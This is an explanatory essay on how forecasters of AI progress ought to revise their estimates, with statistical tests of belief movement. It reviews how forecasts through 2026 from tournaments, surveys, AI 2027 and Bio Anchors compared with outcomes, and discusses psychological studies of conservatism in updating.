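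The rule also limits the chance that forecasters can give to a large rise in their own estimates. The probability they assign to a claim can have at most a 1 in 2 chance of ever doubling and a 1 in 10 chance of ever rising tenfold. Suppose someone puts a risk at 0.1% but would go above 1% if a leading scientific journal published the argument for it. To follow the rule, they must think such a paper has less than a 10% chance of appearing.

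All this assumes that the later belief will be more reliable. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against defending an old number to stay consistent, and thinks that if it was wrong, it is better to say "oops" and change it at once.

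### What a run of revisions proves

The average change a forecaster expects in an estimate should be zero, but the most likely change can still be predictable. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore don't necessarily mean that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. The average is still 8%, because there is a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower their estimate to zero.

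People who think AGI will probably arrive and will probably be safe are in this position, and can expect to become more worried before they become less so. The boat's passengers can expect a rise of only two points, though. If they jump to 50% after seeing no sign, either they have learned something else or the 8% was wrong.

People whose views the crowd later adopts can also easily get too much credit. Suppose a crowd gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, one person says 99% each time, and nine of the events happen. The crowd moves towards that person nine times out of ten, but the person's average Brier score is 0.098, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.09.

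A single run of revisions is weak evidence of a mistake, unless the total change is very large. For example, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reported that early in 2026 he moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. That change alone doesn't mean the earlier date was careless. A pattern across many unrelated questions is much stronger evidence. If events that a forecaster puts at 20% happen 40% of the time, the forecasts are too low. But questions about AI timelines are mostly related, because one surprising model can change the answers to all of them.

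### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. If someone revises correctly, then on average

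total movement = fall in uncertainty

One of their examples is a politician who will win an election by avoiding gaffes until the vote. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the chance of winning is 12.5%. The possible histories are:

| Gaffe | Probability | Chance of winning over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1/2 | 12.5%, 0% | 0.016 |
| Week 2 | 1/4 | 12.5%, 25%, 0% | 0.078 |
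| Week 3 | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.328 |
| None | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.328 |

The probability-weighted average movement is 0.109, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.125 × 0.875. In the last row, the forecast rises three consecutive times although nothing happens, and every revision is correct.

The test can show that someone changes their mind too much. For a question that starts at 50%, movement above 2.69 has less than a 5% chance if the person is revising correctly. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so 17 swings exceed that threshold. Too little movement on a single question doesn't prove a mistake, because many tiny correct revisions also add up to almost no movement.

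Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, so as a group they changed their minds too much. But the researchers note that the test is poor at detecting a steady drift towards one answer, the error that critics of AI forecasters usually have in mind.

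Forecasters can't apply the test to an expected year alone, because a small chance of a date centuries away might reasonably make the average jump back and forth by decades. They need to record the probability of a definite event, such as AGI by 2030. Suppose someone's probability rose from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. The movement is 0.055. On average, uncertainty should fall by the same amount, but here it rose by 0.16. This can happen once to a careful forecaster, but if it kept happening on unrelated questions, the forecaster's starting probabilities would be too confident.

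### When a year passes without AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive should change even when there is no news. Once a year has passed without AGI, the forecaster should redistribute that year's probability among the remaining possibilities, in proportion to how likely each already was. In the table below, a forecaster starts in January 2027 and learns only that AGI has not arrived.

| When AGI arrives | Forecast in January 2027 | No AGI by the end of 2027 | No AGI by the end of 2029 |
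|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | – | – |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% | – |
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% | – |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 2035–2049 | 15% | 18.75% | 30% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 15% | 18.75% | 30% |
| Median date | End of 2029 | Mid-2032 | End of 2039 |

Over three years, the median moves ten years later. The chance of AGI by the end of 2034 falls from 70% to 40%, but the chance that it arrives in 2030–2034 doubles. The January 2027 forecast already implied all of these numbers, so the forecaster has not changed their mind.

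Delay can also make a forecast more spread out. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project expects uncertainty about dates to shrink on average, but says it could grow if AI seems to be taking longer, because the remaining probability would cover more years. A long wait can raise doubts about whether the current approach to building AI will work. Ord, whose median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough to reach AGI.

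How much should decades of failure count against AGI? Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success. After n years of failure, the estimated chance for the next year is

v / (v/f + n)

where f is the estimate for the first year of research. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly the estimate changes. If f is 1 in 300 and v is 1, then 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, lower the estimate to 1 in 364. With v at 5, it falls only to 1 in 313.

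Davidson found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tended to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but did not justify a figure below 5%. Anyone who went lower must have assumed from the start that AGI was very hard, or had other evidence. Davidson deliberately left out how good AI systems are, so his model can't provide a complete forecast in 2026. But it does show that earlier researchers' failure to build AGI is not enough, alone, to dismiss it.

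### When slow revision is right

Weak evidence should change a belief only slightly, even if it keeps arriving. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. One theory is that each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and the other is that the risk is zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three new types delivered without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, a few months without an AI breakthrough are little evidence of a plateau if breakthroughs are rare anyway.

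Noisy measurements also deserve a small response. If a forecaster's uncertainty and a measurement's error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and e, the forecaster should move this fraction of the way to the new measurement:

s² / (s² + e²)

The forecaster goes halfway when the two are equal, but only a tenth of the way when the error is three times as large. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming are this uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. It also cites a survey of Anthropic's staff that put the speed-up at 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2. His colleague Halstead lowered their model's 70% chance of an AI that could replace a company's programmers by January 2030 to 60%, partly because the model might have left something out.

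Several results may amount to only one piece of evidence. Three independent findings that each favour a claim by 4 to 1 together favour it by 64 to 1, but if the second and third repeat the first, the total is still 4 to 1. Kokotajlo was struck that projections from time horizons, programming speed-ups and AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same date. But the same person had chosen the assumptions for all three, and according to the update, there may have been an unconscious bias towards existing views. He became only somewhat more confident, which seems right.

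A forecaster can also have strong reasons for the original belief. Davidson imagines someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. Laplace's rule gives roughly this answer because it uses only the building's age. But people know that most buildings last for decades, so another month without a collapse should hardly change their estimate. An AI forecaster can resist new evidence in the same way only if the old forecast has equally solid support, and a feeling that human level must be special is not enough.

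A forecast should still change quickly when the evidence is strong. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets.

### Capability and consequences

A new result may change a forecast of what AI can do without changing what would follow from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to superintelligence by 2035. If it arrives, they see a 40% chance of mass unemployment by 2040, and otherwise a 5% chance. The overall chance of mass unemployment is then 15.5%. If an impressive new model doubles the first number to 60%, the overall chance becomes

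60% × 40% + 40% × 5% = 26%

A forecaster who jumps to 50% instead has also raised the 40% or the 5%, which the model's test scores don't justify. If the forecaster had already expected the model to score this well, the scores don't explain the 60% either.

Ord thinks the consequences could come late because a superintelligence in a data centre would lack experience, like an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. Running a large company takes knowledge of its people and experience of crises that may come only once a decade. He thinks such a system could take from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that had not happened yet. Steady employment among senior managers a year after superintelligence arrived would therefore be weak evidence that it was less capable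 than people thought.

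## How AI forecasts compared with outcomes, and how they were revised

Many AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Most forecasts of test scores, company revenue and mathematical results were too low, even those by people with excellent records on other subjects. In their boldest predictions, company leaders usually expected events too soon. Forecasts that the public would become much more worried about AI in 2025 were also wrong.

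### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants, 169 superforecasters and subject experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and had incentives to be both accurate and persuasive. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

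| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By Bayes' rule, each of the four outcomes favours the experts over the superforecasters as guides to AI by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they are not much more evidence than one alone, because better language models lay behind all four. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a 1 in 500 chance of all four and the superforecasters' forecasts a 1 in 32,000 chance, a ratio of about 65 to 1.

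The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

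Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so the results are little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

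### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives the questions, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The 421 respondents found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group far more optimistic about the pace of progress than most AI researchers.

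| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
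| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, which made the FrontierMath question much easier for anyone who answered later.

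On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Respondents reasoned that companies would work hard on this benchmark and that scores would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI agrees with most of that reasoning and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stayed lower. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

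The error on revenue was the largest. The survey's starting value used an old figure for OpenAI, and the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year when 2025 began. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting value would still have given only $19.2 billion, far below the result.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had correctly doubted that models would devise truly new threats, but they had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

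People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in this survey as people who expected them later. Someone can forecast benchmark scores accurately and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AI will replace workers.

### The expert panel and the surprise in mathematics

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the first results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with the state of AI in October 2026.

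| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

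Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025. AI Digest's respondents, who were more bullish than most of the panel, had correctly expected a score of 40% a year sooner.

AI advanced in research mathematics much faster than the typical AI researcher expected. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

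LEAP's experts were more optimistic but divided. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected original insights to be much harder for models than difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

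### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the scenario with events and found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because the project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

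The individual results varied. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. For METR's time horizon, the result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress ran at 66% of the curve in a graph that the project had published with an error, but at 104% of a central forecast from the same model. By August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

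AI progress in the scenario was also faster than its writers expected. The scenario has a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that follows AI closely, notes that the writers thought this would happen about a year and a half later, or about 41 months after publication. Progress at 56% of the scenario's speed would have matched their forecast. By this rough calculation, progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario but slightly faster than the writers had forecast.

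Several well-known people have predicted too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one success, AI's gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
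- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so a more generous judge might have accepted Altman's prediction. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

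The dates in some other forecasts have not arrived yet. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that year, in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He was arguably right, since Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but it is easier to forecast what companies will say than what their systems can do.

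Forecasts of small economic effects have held up. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. He reports that large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared by October 2026. However, someone who expected little from AI in general would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

### Does the choice of questions bias the score?

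A single question can change the average error of a set of forecasts a lot. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was too low by an average of 6.6 points, but by only 2.1 points when Cybench is excluded.

The choice of questions can also make forecasters look hasty or slow. AI Forecast Ledger collects the predictions that got the most attention, usually by promising something dramatic soon. Todd's examples include several benchmarks, on which companies deliberately try to raise their scores. The 2022 tournament had many questions about rare events and quantities that change slowly, so a rule that predicted no change did well.

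Timing creates a less obvious bias. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040, and these odds are correct. By the end of 2026, about ten milestones will have happened, all many years before their median date, and none can be late yet. A list of settled forecasts would then contain about ten that were too slow and none that were too fast, even though the forecasters made no mistake.

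The researchers' date of 2054 is open to this objection. A better test would compare the chance they gave of such milestones happening by 2026 with how many had happened by then. The bias doesn't affect forecasts of a score or a revenue figure on a fixed date, because those can prove too high or too low once the date arrives. In those forecasts, forecasters from several groups underestimated AI's performance in mathematics and programming, as well as its revenue. The choice of milestones therefore affects the size of the error, but not the conclusion that most people have expected too little of AI since 2022.

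### Why Bio Anchors was too late

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s came from a model rather than a survey. Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. She took a weighted average of five guesses based on biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, then calculated when companies would be able to afford that much computation. The median date was in the 2050s.

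Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Cotra's Bio Anchors report has held up. She was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year. She based her estimate mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task that had become easy, and progress was much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier. She had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the report than on any other.

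Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made a large difference. "Effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. The distance from the AI of 2020 to human level in the model was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The time needed to cover it is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

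That is 2042 or 2032, counting from 2020. More careful calculations give similar dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Her model's forecast was overconfident partly because she used fixed numbers for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had allowed for a wide range of possible rates, the median date might have stayed in the 2050s, but early dates would have seemed much more likely. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

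### How researchers and panels revised

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and another group ran a similar survey in 2019. According to that group's *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed at first, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 among researchers who first took part in 2019. Researchers who answered both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

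The biggest change in forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts calls the fourteen months between the surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, "eventful".

Part of the 13-year change may have come from asking different people, since the sample grew from 738 researchers at two conferences to 2,778 at six venues. The wording of the question made a much larger difference. The researchers' median estimate for when all occupations would be fully automatable was 2116. That is 69 years later than their median for when machines would outperform people at every task, although such machines could presumably do every job. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*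 (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst must also decide how to fit a curve through them and how to combine the curves.

LEAP provides a better measure of revision, because many of the same people answered twice. In its first wave, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in April and May 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the average change:

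| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters raised their forecasts most, but they started lower and still ended slightly below the experts. Over nine months in which new models came out, about 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

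In the same wave, the experts and superforecasters both thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are late partly because the definition required a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

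The panel's short-term forecasts were out of date within three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

It is possible to work out what growth rate the experts had in mind. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and they allowed 8.4 months for it, so the implied doubling time was

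8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months

This almost exactly matches the trend that METR first reported in 2025, which was slower than the one it had measured since. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast. The median expert also did not expect 8-hour tasks at 80% success until 2030. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months after the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

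### Cotra and the AI Futures Project

Some specialists publish their forecasts often and explain each change. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little because progress might have sped up.

After METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, she withdrew the forecast in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), published on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She didn't take the estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and other large programs, though imperfectly. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, which would require it to double about every 3.3 months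 from 12 hours in February.

Cotra had finished third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey, so even one of the best forecasters of 2025 was far too cautious a few weeks into 2026. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, which some colleagues thought too high. But she kept that estimate at about 10% after Opus 4.6, because models still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

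The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction twice. During 2025 its members moved their dates later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo attributing this to better models of AI progress and "slightly slower than expected progress in general". According to 80,000 Hours, the first version of the project's model did not account for improvements becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. Correcting this alone added one to two years.

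In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for revising their forecasts. METR had improved its tests, new models had continued the fast trend, and both men now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year. The August forecasts were also based on programming speed-ups and revenue. They apply only if companies go as fast as the technology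 allows, so a deliberate pause would not make them wrong.

The sharpest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather depend on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

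Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

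A result so unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, the November revision was too large.

### Who revised most, and did it help?

Moving a date by a year means more when the event is close. One way to allow for this is to divide each change by the time that was left:

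| Forecaster | Change in median | Share of the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | About a third |
| Kokotajlo, January to August 2026 | Late 2029 to November 2027 | About half |
| Lifland, January to August 2026 | Early 2032 to January 2030 | About a third |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 to April 2026 | 2032 to 2031 | About a seventh |

By this measure, Kokotajlo revised his forecast the most, even before November. FutureSearch, whose staff helped with the original forecasts for *AI 2027*, revised its forecast the least of those in the table. After Anthropic's Mythos model and Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began to resemble events in the scenario, FutureSearch moved its date by only a year, because it still expects research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government interference to slow AI down. In LEAP, the public's answers hardly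 changed.

Frequent revision did not always make forecasts more accurate. The researchers who moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076 did so shortly before the rapid rise of language models. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that many experts were shortening their timelines again by February 2026. It thinks opinion probably shifts more than the technology does, in both directions. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, its members' forecasts were more accurate in April 2025 than after nine months of revisions.

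Revision helped most when forecasters corrected a specific mistake. Todd had often placed his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also missed that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that. Cotra's correction was clearly an improvement too, since her original forecast would have allowed only one doubling in the last ten months of 2026. It is harder to say whether 100 hours was the right replacement, because METR has few tasks long enough to test it.

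## Psychological reasons for slow revision

Most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated AI, and many continued to do so after new models had exceeded their earlier forecasts. Psychologists have studied slow revision since the 1960s, mostly in experiments where they could calculate how much people should have changed their minds. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, because it isn't known exactly how much a new model or proof should change a forecast. The experiments can show that a bias exists and how large it is, but they rarely show that it caused a particular AI forecast to fail.

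### Conservatism and the bags of poker chips

Conservatism, in the psychology of judgment, means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants. The classic experiment uses two kinds of bag. One holds 70 red poker chips and 30 blue, and the other holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. Suppose that twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are

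(7/3)⁸⁻⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

or about 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%.

Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, describes an early version with five students at the University of Michigan, who each watched 24 sequences of 20 chips. When the evidence justified more than 99.9%, they gave 80% to 90%. Their answers were cautious in a very regular way, which a simple formula describes:

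odds after = odds before × Lᵏ

Here L is the true strength of the evidence, and k is 1 for someone who revises correctly. In a follow-up, students who answered in odds had an average k of about a third, which turns 30 to 1 into about 3 to 1, or 76%. Students who answered in probabilities were even more cautious. In a 1968 essay, *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards gave the rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as they should after one.

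In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities or on how many chips people had seen. People were less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence. Paying them for accuracy reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Edwards thought that people understand the evidence from each poker chip but combine that evidence badly. He proposed that people judge each piece of evidence separately and let a computer multiply the judgments. Someone forecasting AI could do the same by hand, as long as the pieces of evidence don't all repeat the same information.

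The students may also have distrusted the experimenter. They acted as if the bags' contents were split about 55–45 rather than 70–30, and people who doubt what an experimenter tells them are right to revise less. AI forecasters often have good reason to doubt the results they see, since companies choose which ones to publish.

Conservatism could explain why about three-quarters of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel hardly changed their forecasts of AI's impact over nine months in which new models were released. But forecasters who had expected those models would also have kept their forecasts the same. A proper test would be to ask forecasters in advance how much a particular result should change their forecasts, and then check whether they changed them by that much once the result was known.

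### Weak evidence and strong evidence

People don't underreact to everything. Edwards's students overreacted when the evidence was nearly worthless. Augenblick and colleagues studied this with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. Participants started at 50% and saw one signal, much like a single chip. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

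Strength here is the natural logarithm of the odds that the signal justifies. The curve implies these typical answers:

| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The researchers think people perceive the strength of evidence only vaguely, so their estimates drift towards a moderate value, which is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones. In support of this explanation, participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors of both kinds, and practice reduced both. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

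The same pattern appeared where people had serious money at stake, in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news provided little information about it, and too little near the end, when news was informative. For the options, the change happened roughly two weeks before they expired.

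A forecast of AGI by 2040 resembles an option with a long time to run. If AI forecasters behave like traders in such options, they will overreact to ordinary news, and their predicted dates will swing back and forth. They would probably be slow to revise mainly when a result is strong evidence, such as an AI proof of a famous conjecture. Nobody has tested this on AI forecasts, where people dispute how strong each piece of evidence is.

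In a further treatment, Augenblick and colleagues found that people paid too little attention to how many signals they had received. A person can therefore overreact to each benchmark score and still underreact to fifty scores that agree.

### Misjudging exponential growth

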